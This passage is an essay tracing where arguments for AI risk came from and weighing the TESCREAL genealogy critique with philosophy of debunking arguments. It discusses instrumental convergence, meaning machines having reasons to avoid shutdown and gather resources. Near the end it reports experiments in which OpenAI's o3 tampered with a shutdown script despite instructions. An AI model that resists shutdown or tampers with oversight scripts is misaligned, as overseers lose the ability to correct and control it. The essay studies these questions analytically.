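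Vinge is a borderline case. He cites Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec, both of whom Bostrom counts among transhumanism's forerunners or members, and the Extropians read him eagerly. But he presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA, and had raised the subject in a magazine in 1983, five years before *Extropy* began. Yudkowsky discovered the Singularity in Vinge's writing. Of these claims, the intelligence explosion therefore has the best-documented history. It passed from Good to Vinge to Yudkowsky, and entered the seven movements from outside.

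### Resources and the off switch

Wiener's factory ruins its owner without fighting him. The claim that a machine would have reason to fight came much later, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to state it in general form. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that certain aims would appear in sufficiently advanced systems whatever their designers intended. A machine built only to play chess, for example, would play more games if it had more computers, fewer if somebody changed its goal, and none if somebody unplugged it. So it has a reason to gather resources, keep its goal as it is and protect itself, although its only goal is to play chess. Omohundro was arguing against the assumption that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless."

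Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If its goal is a random ranking of the 100 outcomes, the chance that being switched off ranks first is 1 in 100, so for 99% of possible goals the agent prefers to stay on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind.

The weak point is the random ranking. Developers choose goals deliberately, and one who rewards a system for accepting shutdown may get a system that accepts it. In 2008 the AI researcher Mark Waser made a different objection, arguing that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics because cooperation is beneficial. This is plausible between agents of similar strength, but less so when one has nothing to fear from the others.

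Omohundro had loose ties to the bundle. He spoke about self-improving AI at the Singularity Institute's summit in 2007. He presented the drives at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis on 3 March 2008 (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), and Ben Goertzel co-edited the proceedings. The institute took up the argument quickly. Carl Shulman wrote a paper on it for the institute in 2010, which is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*.

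The members of the bundle also did not learn the point only from Omohundro. In 2002 Bostrom gave the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, and Yudkowsky had used the same kind of example in 2001. Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, credit a very similar example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, but give no date for it. The movements were early to this claim, and people close to them developed most of the argument for it.

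### Intelligence without good ends

The arguments so far don't rule out that a superintelligence would be clever enough to behave well, as Yudkowsky expected in 1997. Bostrom named the contrary view the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

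In the same paper, Bostrom gave Omohundro's idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and narrowed it. He claimed that machines with a wide range of goals would have similar intermediate aims, but not that every machine would pursue them.

The orthogonality thesis implies only that a badly motivated superintelligence is possible. How likely one is depends on how people train it. Philosophers who think that moral truths move any fully rational agent may reject the thesis, but Bostrom can reply that intelligence, as he defines it, doesn't require that kind of rationality. A machine might be extremely good at planning but lack whatever else makes moral truths compelling, and it would be no less dangerous.

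This claim belongs to the bundle more clearly than any of the others. David Hume made a related argument in the eighteenth century, that reason alone can't tell us what to want, but he was thinking about people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom applied the idea to machines.

The historian Thomas Moynihan goes back further in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He compares unaligned superintelligence with the God of some late medieval theologians, a being of unlimited power whom no human idea of goodness could bind. He thinks inherited religious habits still affect how people talk about AI, especially their expectation that history will end in a perfect state. Moynihan works at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, and he says these echoes don't make the risks unreal. His comparison also shows why historians need evidence of transmission as well as resemblance, since William of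 Ockham's similarity to Bostrom on this one point doesn't make AI safety a Franciscan movement.

### From separate warnings to one argument

| Claim | First clear statement | Author's ties to the seven movements | Route to later writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may take control | Butler, 1863; Turing, 1951 | None | Turing and Wiener both cite Butler |
| A machine may pursue a purpose we didn't mean | Wiener, 1960 | None | Russell quotes Wiener; no route to Yudkowsky shown |
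| Machines that design machines set off an intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | None when he wrote | Vinge quotes Good, and Yudkowsky read Vinge |
| People can't safely confine a superhuman mind | Vinge, 1993 | Loose: cites Drexler and Moravec | The Extropians discussed him at length |
| Most goals give reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Omohundro, 2008 | Loose: spoke at the Singularity Summit | Shulman in 2010, Bostrom in 2012 |
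| Intelligence and final goals can vary independently | Bostrom, 2012 | Central member | His *Superintelligence*, 2014 |

The first three claims are older than the movements and came from people outside them. The next two came from people who were neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the movements, and the last was developed inside them.

None of the claims alone predicts human extinction. In Wiener's bottle factory, the controller has the wrong purpose, but the owner eventually turns it off, so the only harm is his bankruptcy. If Omohundro is right, a more capable controller would have a reason to stop him. If Good is right, it might become capable enough to succeed. If Bostrom is right, no increase in intelligence would make it abandon the goal of making bottles. If all four claims are true, the controller could end up killing everyone, but that outcome is much less likely if any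 one of them is false.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom combined these ideas. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited contained most of them, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presented the whole argument to a wide audience. People in the TESCREAL movements also founded the first institutes on the subject and supplied much of its vocabulary, including "existential risk" and "Friendly AI". "Alignment" has more mixed origins. Russell helped to establish the term in 2014, when he called for AI that is "provably aligned with human values".

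Gebru and Torres are right that the full argument for AI risk came from the seven movements, but wrong if they mean that its parts did too. This matters because people can use the parts separately. A regulator who worries that a trading system will pursue the wrong target needs only Wiener's argument.

### Remarks that started no movement

Defenders of the TESCREAL account can reply that Turing and Good made isolated remarks. Turing's radio remarks did not lead anyone to found an institute. Most of Good's paper is about how neural circuits might store meaning, and only a few paragraphs discuss the intelligence explosion. Defenders can add that these passages would be curiosities if the Extropians and their successors had not looked for forerunners, much as Patrick Matthew's appendix on natural selection was before Darwin made the subject famous.

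Much of this is true. For about thirty-five years after Good's paper, nobody organised research on how to control a superintelligence, until Yudkowsky's institute did. The institute deserves the credit or the blame for acting on an idea that others had not acted on.

But the remarks were less isolated than Matthew's. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler. Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines over chess at Bletchley, and Vinge built on Good's work. Taylor and Dorin describe today's debate as the continuation of a conversation more than 150 years old, and the citations support them for this part of it. Popular fiction has brought the idea to far more people than any institute has. Forty years before Omohundro's paper, Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect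 it.

The reply shows that the seven movements were necessary, or nearly so, for the field of AI safety to exist when it did, but not that they were necessary for concern about AI risk. Someone who had read only Wiener and Good in 1970 already had the two most important reasons to be careful, and those reasons would have felt urgent once that person saw machines becoming capable.

### What changed three scientists' minds

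Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are useful test cases because all three built their reputations in AI before they warned about it, and none started out in the movements. The evidence below comes mainly from their own accounts, which are direct but especially easy to tidy up in hindsight.

The first edition of Russell's AI textbook, published in 1995, ended with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. According to *Human Compatible*, he went public with his concern in 2013, when he told an audience at a London art gallery that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future. The following spring, he wrote an article in the Huffington Post with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the creation of AI would be a bigger event than any before it, but that "it might also be the last",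 a line quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*.

Russell attributes the risk to a flaw in his own field's definition of success. Researchers had aimed to build machines that pursue whatever objective people give them. Since people can't state their objectives completely, such machines become more dangerous as they become more capable. Russell credits this argument to Wiener. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to let people switch them off.

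Russell also knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work. The 2009 edition of his textbook discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Omohundro's chess program, so he had met the TESCREAL bundle's arguments four years before he went public with his concern. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a year after Russell's London talk, too late to have started that concern, though he praised the book warmly on its cover. Russell seems to have combined two lines of thought, one of which began outside the movements.

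Hinton's case is clearer because a New Yorker journalist recorded his views before he changed his mind. The journalist watched him talk with Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015. Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He was also gloomy about the result, saying there was no good record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He had heard the argument from Bostrom, its best-known advocate, and largely agreed with it, but he continued his research, partly because, as he told Bostrom, the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

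In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely. He said he had assumed for years that making neural networks more like brains would make them better. While working on computers that might learn as brains do, he began to suspect that the digital kind were already superior. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. Digital copies of a model can also share what they learn by copying the strengths of their connections, while a human teacher has to put knowledge into words.

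Hinton did not get any of this from Bostrom. Bostrom had listed the ability to share memories among the advantages of digital minds, and Turing had said that machines would sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but Hinton reached his similar view through his own research. It changed his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. He had thought this was thirty to fifty years away or more, and now expected it much sooner. To explain why such machines would be dangerous, he uses the argument about intermediate aims, that a system able to set its own subgoals will soon find that getting more control helps with almost everything. Here he does owe something to Omohundro and Bostrom, directly or at second hand.

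Bengio's account is similar but less technical. He has written that he had known about the arguments for years, from students and Russell's book among other sources, but did not take them to heart because he thought human-level AI was decades away or further. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, led him to conclude within months that superhuman AI might be five to twenty years away, and he has described thinking about what this meant for his children and grandson. He has also said that he had looked away from the risks earlier partly because nobody likes to think that their life's work might do great harm.

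Gebru's story that Bengio suddenly changed his mind about AI risk after talking to Tegmark doesn't fit their history. The two men had known each other for years, and Bengio had spoken at a 2017 conference held by Tegmark's institute. A conversation in 2023 may well have helped, but Bengio had heard the message many times before without being persuaded.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when the evidence about AI systems changed, while the argument stayed the same. The systems were therefore the immediate cause, but the movements were still relevant, because both men had an argument ready when the systems arrived and had got some of it from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and people influenced by them. Nobody can say whether Hinton would have worked out the argument himself from a sentence about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, but he would have needed little more to do so.

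Yann LeCun is a good check on this account. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same research. He had also heard the same arguments from the movements and watched the same systems improve, including ChatGPT, but he still thinks the fear of extinction is absurd.

### What surveys of AI researchers can show

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them took part, about 15% of those invited. Grace's team asked some respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability of the same outcome arising from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%.

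The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind and were swayed by the wording. Respondents may also have been more interested in the subject than non-respondents, although the survey covered many other topics. The results are three years old and predate much of the progress that might have changed them. They still show that a good part of the field thought the danger worth taking seriously, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome this bad at 10% or more.

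The survey results don't show that these researchers came to the view independently. Grace runs AI Impacts, a group that grew out of the same circles as Yudkowsky's institute. Her phrase about permanent disempowerment is close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, so respondents encountered a concept from the TESCREAL bundle in the question itself. By then most of them would also have seen that spring's warnings in the news, including a one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed. Answers from thousands of people who have heard the same argument can't be counted as thousands of independent judgments, and the survey didn't ask where respondents had first encountered the idea.

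An older and much smaller poll is better evidence of independence from the movements. In 1973 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published a poll in Nature of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie had his own reasons for asking, since he had worked at Bletchley with Turing and Good. But neither Max More nor Nick Bostrom could have influenced the poll, because More was nine years old and Bostrom was born a couple of weeks after the article appeared.

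## Whether ancestry counts against an argument

Even if Gebru and Torres were entirely right about the history, and everyone who fears AI got the fear from transhumanists, who got their ideas from eugenicists, it would still be unclear what follows about AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks nothing does. In *Against TESCREALISM* he accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, and says that by the same reasoning anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too.

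He is right about the crudest version of the argument. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) traces the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who warned in 1934 against supposing that the history of a science or an institution "can take the place of a logical analysis of its structure". In 1938 Hans Reichenbach similarly distinguished how somebody arrives at a theory from what justifies it. The Nazis had driven him from his post in Berlin, and he seems to have been responding to their habit of condemning theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin".

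In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) illustrates the fallacy with the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the suggestion is true, anyone who wants to refute Marx on alienation has to find something wrong with his reasons.

Cohen and Nagel also used the name "genetic fallacy" for a second, less famous mistake, which fits part of Torres's account better. The mistake is to treat a logical order as a historical one, as early modern philosophers did when they worked out how language or government must have begun. The founders of GiveWell and Giving What We Can didn't follow Torres's path from utopian planning through Rationalism and effective altruism to longtermism, though it is easy to believe as history because it makes sense as reasoning.

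### When a belief's origin does matter

If I decide whether to believe something by tossing a coin, my belief is unjustified, and pointing this out is no fallacy. Kahane sets out the general form of such a debunking argument:

- *Causal premise*: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- *Epistemic premise*: that process does not track the truth.
- *Conclusion*: the person's belief is unjustified.

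His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much, so her admiration is no evidence that he is admirable. He may still be admirable, though, because a debunking argument can show that a belief is unjustified but not that it is false.

The causal premise is also harder to establish than it looks. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. Every belief has accidents of this kind in its history. To debunk a belief, a critic must show that the accidents explain it so completely that good reasons played no part. A person may also adopt a belief for a bad reason and later find better ones, after which the bad reason no longer matters.

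Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts from an even simpler case. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. The objection "you just believe that because you spent years on LessWrong" therefore depends on the word "just", which implies that those years supplied no good reasons for the belief. They might have supplied social pressure, arguments, or a good deal of both.

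Srinivasan doubts that even a careful debunking argument succeeds, and she lists White among the philosophers who share her doubt. In what she considers the best version, a belief isn't knowledge if the method that produced it could easily have produced a false one. But people disagree about what the method was. A critic might say that Srinivasan is a feminist because her education made her one, while she would say that she reflected on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. Nobody can choose between these descriptions without already having a view about whether feminism is well founded. The same problem arises when a critic describes an AI safety researcher's method as "believing what the people around you believe" and the researcher describes it as "reading the arguments and testing the models".

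Her other objection, developed in *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), is that the debunker's argument undermines itself. Philosophers are much more likely to accept the principle about easily mistaken methods if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If that kind of history makes a belief unjustified, then belief in the principle is unjustified too.

Srinivasan thinks people still have to reckon with where their beliefs came from. Someone who learns how easily they might have believed the opposite, and carries on as before, has to think they were lucky. She calls this genealogical luck. The claim to have been lucky is sometimes easy to defend. William Paley, who argued that living things must have a designer, died before Darwin was born, and we can be fairly confident that Darwin's evidence would have changed his mind. A Christian can rarely be as confident that evidence would change a Hindu's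 mind. The dispute between Gebru and Yudkowsky about AI is partly of each kind. They disagree about what machines will be able to do, which evidence will eventually settle, and about what sort of future is worth wanting, which evidence may not settle.

### Trying the argument on AI risk

A debunking argument targets a particular person's belief, so its strength varies from person to person. It fails against Hinton, who had known the case for AI risk for years and became alarmed only when the systems improved. He changed his mind, unlike the doting mother in Kahane's example, who would have believed the same thing whatever happened. The argument is also weak against Yudkowsky, because the Extropians' optimism pushed him away from fearing AI, and he came to fear it by finding a mistake in his own reasoning.

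A better target would be a student who moves into a house full of Rationalists, hears them put the chance of doom at 30%, and within a month says 30% too. If the student hasn't examined any of the arguments, the causal premise is probably true.

The epistemic premise raises the question of whether an influence would make people overrate or underrate the danger. Contempt for people with low IQ scores is ugly, but it doesn't obviously make anyone more likely to think that a machine will escape control. The best attempt to connect the two is Cave's suggestion that people have learned to equate intelligence with dominance. Hope for a technological paradise ought to make people underrate the danger, as it did Yudkowsky in the 1990s. Vanity, which Gebru suspected in the scientists who took up the cause, is a more plausible source of bias, because wanting to feel important would incline them to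 believe in a catastrophe only they could prevent.

Selection may matter even more. Kahane describes an argument by the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users any pleasures they like. Most philosophers think that people's reluctance to plug in refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of the unconvinced become philosophers, so agreement among philosophers is weaker evidence than it looks. The same selection happens in AI safety. People who find the case for AI risk weak seldom take jobs reducing it, so a poll of the field would show overwhelming support for the case even if it persuaded only one in fifty of the people who heard it.

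But the movements also did some things that help people find the truth. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in public, and LessWrong's readers voted Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute to the top of the site. A community that was only protecting a creed would probably not have done that.

The argument for AI risk also has parts, and ancestry bears on some of them much more than on others.

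| Step | What supports it | Does ancestry matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may build systems that are better than people at reaching real-world goals | Tests of particular abilities | Very little, because outsiders can run the tests |
| They may fail to give those systems the goals they intended | Experiments and incidents | Very little |
| A system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction | Omohundro's argument, later theorems, behaviour in tests | Not to the theorems, but somewhat to the judgement that real systems resemble them |
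| Such a system could overcome everyone who opposed it and would end up killing them | Scenarios and expert judgement | A good deal |
| The loss of future generations matters far more than the deaths of people now alive | Moral intuition | Most of all |

This pattern follows from Kahane's point that reasons in ethics eventually run out and people fall back on intuition. If the origin of the intuition is suspect, the belief may have no other support. Whether it is good in itself to create happy people is a question of that kind, and it is fair to ask how far longtermists' answer comes from spending years among people who favor calculations with very large numbers. But concern about AI risk doesn't depend on that answer, since even a small chance of killing everyone now alive is bad enough to justify it.

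The argument for AI risk depends on the claim that a superintelligence could overcome humanity. No one has seen one try, and informed estimates of its chances range from almost zero to almost certainty. A person who gives a figure is mostly reporting an intuition, and it matters who they learned it from. A genealogy of AI risk is most legitimate as a criticism here, because it gives outsiders a good reason to distrust confident estimates, especially Yudkowsky's, but also low ones from people who learned their optimism at a technology company.

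### What ancestry can weaken

Most people will never check the argument for themselves and have to decide whom to trust, so for them its ancestry is evidence. A reader who learns that the same funder paid for a think tank's report, the institute it cites and the fellowship of the journalist who covered it should find the three together less convincing. The reader should also consider which subjects the history is relevant to. Bostrom's 1996 email is a strong reason to distrust his judgement about race, but a much weaker reason to distrust it about machines.

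Ancestry can also affect which dangers get studied. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for much research into other causes of cancer and heart disease. Much of it was respectable science, but the companies used the quantity of it to suggest that smoking might not be to blame. A body of sound studies can mislead people if a funder has chosen the questions. Most donors to AI safety sincerely fear AI and don't want to mislead anybody, so the comparison doesn't apply to their motives. But donors who expect a catastrophe will tend to fund many studies of how it might happen and fewer of what would ordinarily prevent it, and they will tend to leave out harms to people such as the content moderators in Kenya.

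An argument's ancestry doesn't count against it if people can check the argument itself. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a Hindu goddess with some of his formulas. Other mathematicians proved many of his results and found a few of them false, and his account of where they came from didn't help distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Similarly, readers can follow the proofs of Turner's theorems about agents that avoid shutdown without knowing Turner's views on transhumanism, and anyone who doubts that the theorems apply to real systems can say which assumption fails.

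### How much ten people's agreement is worth

We can put numbers on only one thing here, the weight of agreement. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and ten people each supply evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 3.

If the ten pieces of evidence are independent, we multiply the ratios:

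3¹⁰ = 59,049

The odds become about 59 to 1 in favour, a probability of 98%. If nine of the people copied the tenth, we have only one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 3, so the odds are 3 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.3%. Agreement among ten people can therefore make a claim nearly certain or leave it very unlikely, depending on whether they reached their view independently.

Real cases fall somewhere between. When *n* measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, statisticians can estimate how many independent measurements they are worth:

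effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Raising 3 to that power gives a combined ratio of about 7.4, so the odds go from 1 to 1,000 to about 7 to 1,000. Adding more people hardly helps, because at the same correlation a thousand people count as slightly less than two independent ones, which keeps their combined ratio below 9.

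The last formula is only a rough guide. It describes the precision of an average, and opinions about AI aren't repeated measurements of a length. Using the result as an exponent is another loose approximation, and nobody has measured ρ for people who worry about AI. But the general lesson is safe enough to apply to open letters. A thousand signatures from people who have all read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* provide much less than a thousand times the evidence of one signature.

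Kahane quotes a related point that Parfit made about evolution. If natural selection would have given us all some attitude whether or not it was justified, our all having it is no reason to think it justified. Parfit added that this leaves open whether the attitude is justified. In the arithmetic, too, copying still leaves one witness out of ten. So even after we discount everyone who got the argument from Yudkowsky, we still have to assess the argument itself.

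When people examine an argument before repeating it, their agreement also adds some evidence for it, even if they first heard it from the same person. Hinton and Bengio are old collaborators who heard the same case for AI risk and watched the same systems improve, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion but weaker than two independent opinions.

The ρ in the formula is a correlation, and correlation itself has eugenicist origins. Francis Galton, who gave eugenics its name, introduced the idea, and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson developed it. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*, the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns notes that statistics developed through and alongside eugenics. She argues that eugenics was such an ordinary part of early twentieth-century science that the association is too pervasive "to function as a simple taint". If eugenicist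 origins were enough to discredit an idea, researchers couldn't use correlations to look for racial bias in software.

### Is it a secular religion?

When Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL a secular religion, they make another argument from ancestry or resemblance. The German philosopher Karl Löwith made a famous argument of this kind about the whole modern world in 1949. As Moynihan tells it, Löwith held that the idea of progress is the Christian belief in the end of history with God taken out. On Löwith's view, modern people have no right to think they worked the idea out for themselves.

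Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress was not taken from Christianity. During the Middle Ages the apocalypse repeatedly failed to come, while people kept making discoveries and inventions and gradually came to see history as something they made themselves. But Christianity had also taught them to expect answers to huge questions, such as what history is for. They kept asking these questions after they stopped accepting the Christian answers, and looked to progress for new ones. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea moves into a place that an old one has left empty. The new idea can be sound, and goes wrong only when people stretch it to answer everything the old one did.

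Blumenberg's reply lets us accept part of the charge. Wiener's warning that a machine may pursue a purpose we didn't mean doesn't come from the Book of Revelation, though the book may account for some of the warning's audience. The charge has more force against the belief that an aligned superintelligence would end disagreement and give humanity a final, perfect state. Moynihan finds that hope among some of the people worried about AI, and thinks it closely resembles the thousand years of happiness that Christians once expected on Earth. He argues that even with safe and very powerful machines, reasoning beings would go on correcting themselves, so history wouldn't reach a conclusion.

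The resemblance to religion is weaker for the catastrophe. In a religious apocalypse, the moral order of the universe prevails and everything turns out to have had a purpose, whereas extinction leaves a universe with no one in it who could see a purpose. Moynihan regards extinction as a distinctly modern idea for this reason. Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die, believers included, differs from a religious apocalypse in the same way. The conduct of some believers is easier to compare with religion, since the history of sects includes many small groups that thought they alone could save the world.

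Moynihan works in the study of existential risk and has an obvious interest in defending it, but he also applies the criticism to himself. He now thinks he overstretched the idea of extinction at the end of his 2020 book, when he wrote about humanity's task in the cosmos. He also points out that opponents of climate science call its scientists fanatics and their cause a religion. The climate movement may well meet a religious need for some campaigners, but that has no bearing on whether the oceans are warming.

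Van Geuns would rather use "secular religion" as "a guidepost" than as a "gotcha". She applies it to the essays in which Altman and Amodei announce a new age, and asks what happens to the old one. Altman says our parents and grandparents built the "scaffolding" for what comes next. Van Geuns points out that AI companies have trained their models on what those generations wrote and drew, and now sell access by subscription. She thinks the religious language helps make this transfer of ownership look like destiny. She is criticizing the effects of a belief, which she can do without saying whether the new age is coming.

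### What an idea does and whom it serves

Gebru and Torres can defend themselves in the same way. They can say that they never offered the link to eugenics as proof that AI is safe, and that they are criticising the effects of a set of ideas and whose interests it serves. The charge of genetic fallacy would then not apply to them.

Srinivasan has the best defence of this kind of criticism. On her reading, Nietzsche and Foucault were less interested in whether our ideas are true than in what they do, including which practices they sustain and whose power they protect. Her recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argued that the language of human rights took off in the 1970s, that it helped to make Western intervention abroad respectable, and that it let inequality grow by asking only whether people have enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well complain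 that justice or mercy hasn't "done enough". Srinivasan thinks this misses the point, because Moyn was explaining why powerful people found this way of talking so convenient, not blaming human rights for anything or denying that people have them.

Much of Gebru's criticism in 2023 is of this kind, including the complaint that the ideology suits billionaires. Gebru also recalled that when CNN asked Hinton about the harms Gebru had been warning of, he called them minuscule compared with his own worries. The complaint is that the fear draws attention away from other harms, which could be fair even if the fear is well founded.

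History can strengthen a criticism of this kind. Srinivasan argues that a genealogy shows why an idea survived, as well as where it started, and reminds people that others made the idea and they could make a different one. The part of the TESCREAL history that most strengthens the criticism is the founding of the AI companies, which has nothing to do with Galton. Between 2010 and 2021, people who thought AGI could be catastrophic helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Whatever they intended, fear of AGI repeatedly led to another company trying to build it. Anyone who now proposes to reduce the danger by starting a more careful laboratory ought to have an answer to that record.

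But a critic can make most of this argument without appealing to ancestry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s, first as shorthand for a machine as intelligent as people and later as something "central to their marketing efforts". That claim is about how companies use the term, and the evidence for it is in their marketing.

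Claims about an idea's function need evidence as much as claims about its descent do, and the evidence here is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Groups worried about AI risk had sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If talk of catastrophe simply served the companies, one might expect them to have welcomed the bill.

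This defence also has a limit. Real dangers serve people's interests too. Arms manufacturers profit from actual invasions, and it would be reckless to infer from their profits that nobody is about to invade. The defence applies to Gebru's claim that safety talk distracts regulators, but not to her description of superintelligence as "hype", which is a claim about what machines can do or soon will and needs evidence about the machines. DAIR combines claims about ancestry, harm and evasion in a single sentence about the paper, so a reader can easily take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

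### The critics have ancestors too

The same kind of argument can be used against the critics. Van Geuns describes how Torres went from a childhood full of evangelical prophecy to New Atheism, a mid-2000s movement to free public life from religion, then adopted the longtermist vision of the future and later abandoned it. A hostile biographer could say that Torres sees the end times in AI research because Torres has been joining and leaving end-times movements since childhood.

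Gebru had worked for years on the harms of existing systems, lost a job at Google in a dispute over that work, and then watched people with a different worry take over the field's money and attention. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said they were "actually preventing me from doing my job". An unsympathetic biographer would call this professional rivalry. LeCun, who thinks the fear of extinction is absurd, ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta, for years. Investors who call the danger a fantasy often own shares in the companies that would have to slow down. Selection affects the skeptics too, since people who think AGI might kill their children are less likely to join a firm rushing to build it.

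These stories are about as good as the ones people tell about Yudkowsky, and they prove as little. Torres's childhood might have made them too quick to see prophecy, or unusually good at recognising it. Gebru's years of studying failed systems may be the best preparation for judging exaggerated claims about new ones. A background can distort someone's judgement, train it, or do both, and we can tell which only by looking at what they got right.

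Kahane notes that there may be debunking explanations of both sides of a dispute. If that is true of AI risk, someone who has lost their reasons for believing in the danger and their reasons for dismissing it should be unsure, rather than conclude that AI is safe. AI risk concern in its broad form is only the view that a catastrophe is plausible, so a person who can't say whether advanced AI would kill everyone is already close to holding it.

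People who worry about AI risk still need a positive reason to call the danger plausible, because people can't strictly rule out many absurd disasters, and nobody should fund an institute for each of them. The most convincing reasons don't depend on the background of the people who give them.

### Evidence from the systems themselves

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether a machine would let people switch it off. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple maths problems, and partway through, it received a message that the computer would soon shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 tampered with the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

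A genealogist has a reason to distrust this result, because all three researchers worked at Palisade Research, a non-profit that wants people to take the loss of control over AI seriously, and so had a motive to look for alarming behaviour. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a version of the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They changed a few words in the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the models stopped interfering. Once anyone can rerun an experiment, the history of the movement behind it no longer matters to judging its result.

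The result supports the second step of the argument for AI risk, that developers may fail to make a system do what they intend. It also gives the third step a little support, because a system that removes an obstacle to finishing its task is behaving roughly as Omohundro predicted. But the second experiment suggests that the models were handling conflicting instructions badly rather than pursuing a settled aim of staying switched on.

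The fourth step gets almost no support. Tampering with a script during a maths test differs in kind from causing extinction. To cause extinction, a system would need far greater abilities, a reason to use them against people, and a way to defeat everyone who noticed.

Gebru's view also predicts such incidents. If companies rush out general-purpose systems that nobody can test properly, the systems will do things their makers didn't want. Suppose, for illustration, that such incidents are 90% likely if advanced AI will one day escape control, and 80% likely if it will only ever be unreliable. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so the incidents should barely change the view of someone undecided between Gebru and Yudkowsky. The shutdown test is strong evidence only against the view that these systems simply do as they are told.

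Other observations would separate the two views better. Developers can train their models to accept a shutdown. If the interference then disappears and does not return as the models become more capable, that will support the view that it is a fault in a product. If more capable models interfere even when their instructions are clear, and get better at hiding it, the third step will look much stronger and the fourth will be harder to dismiss.
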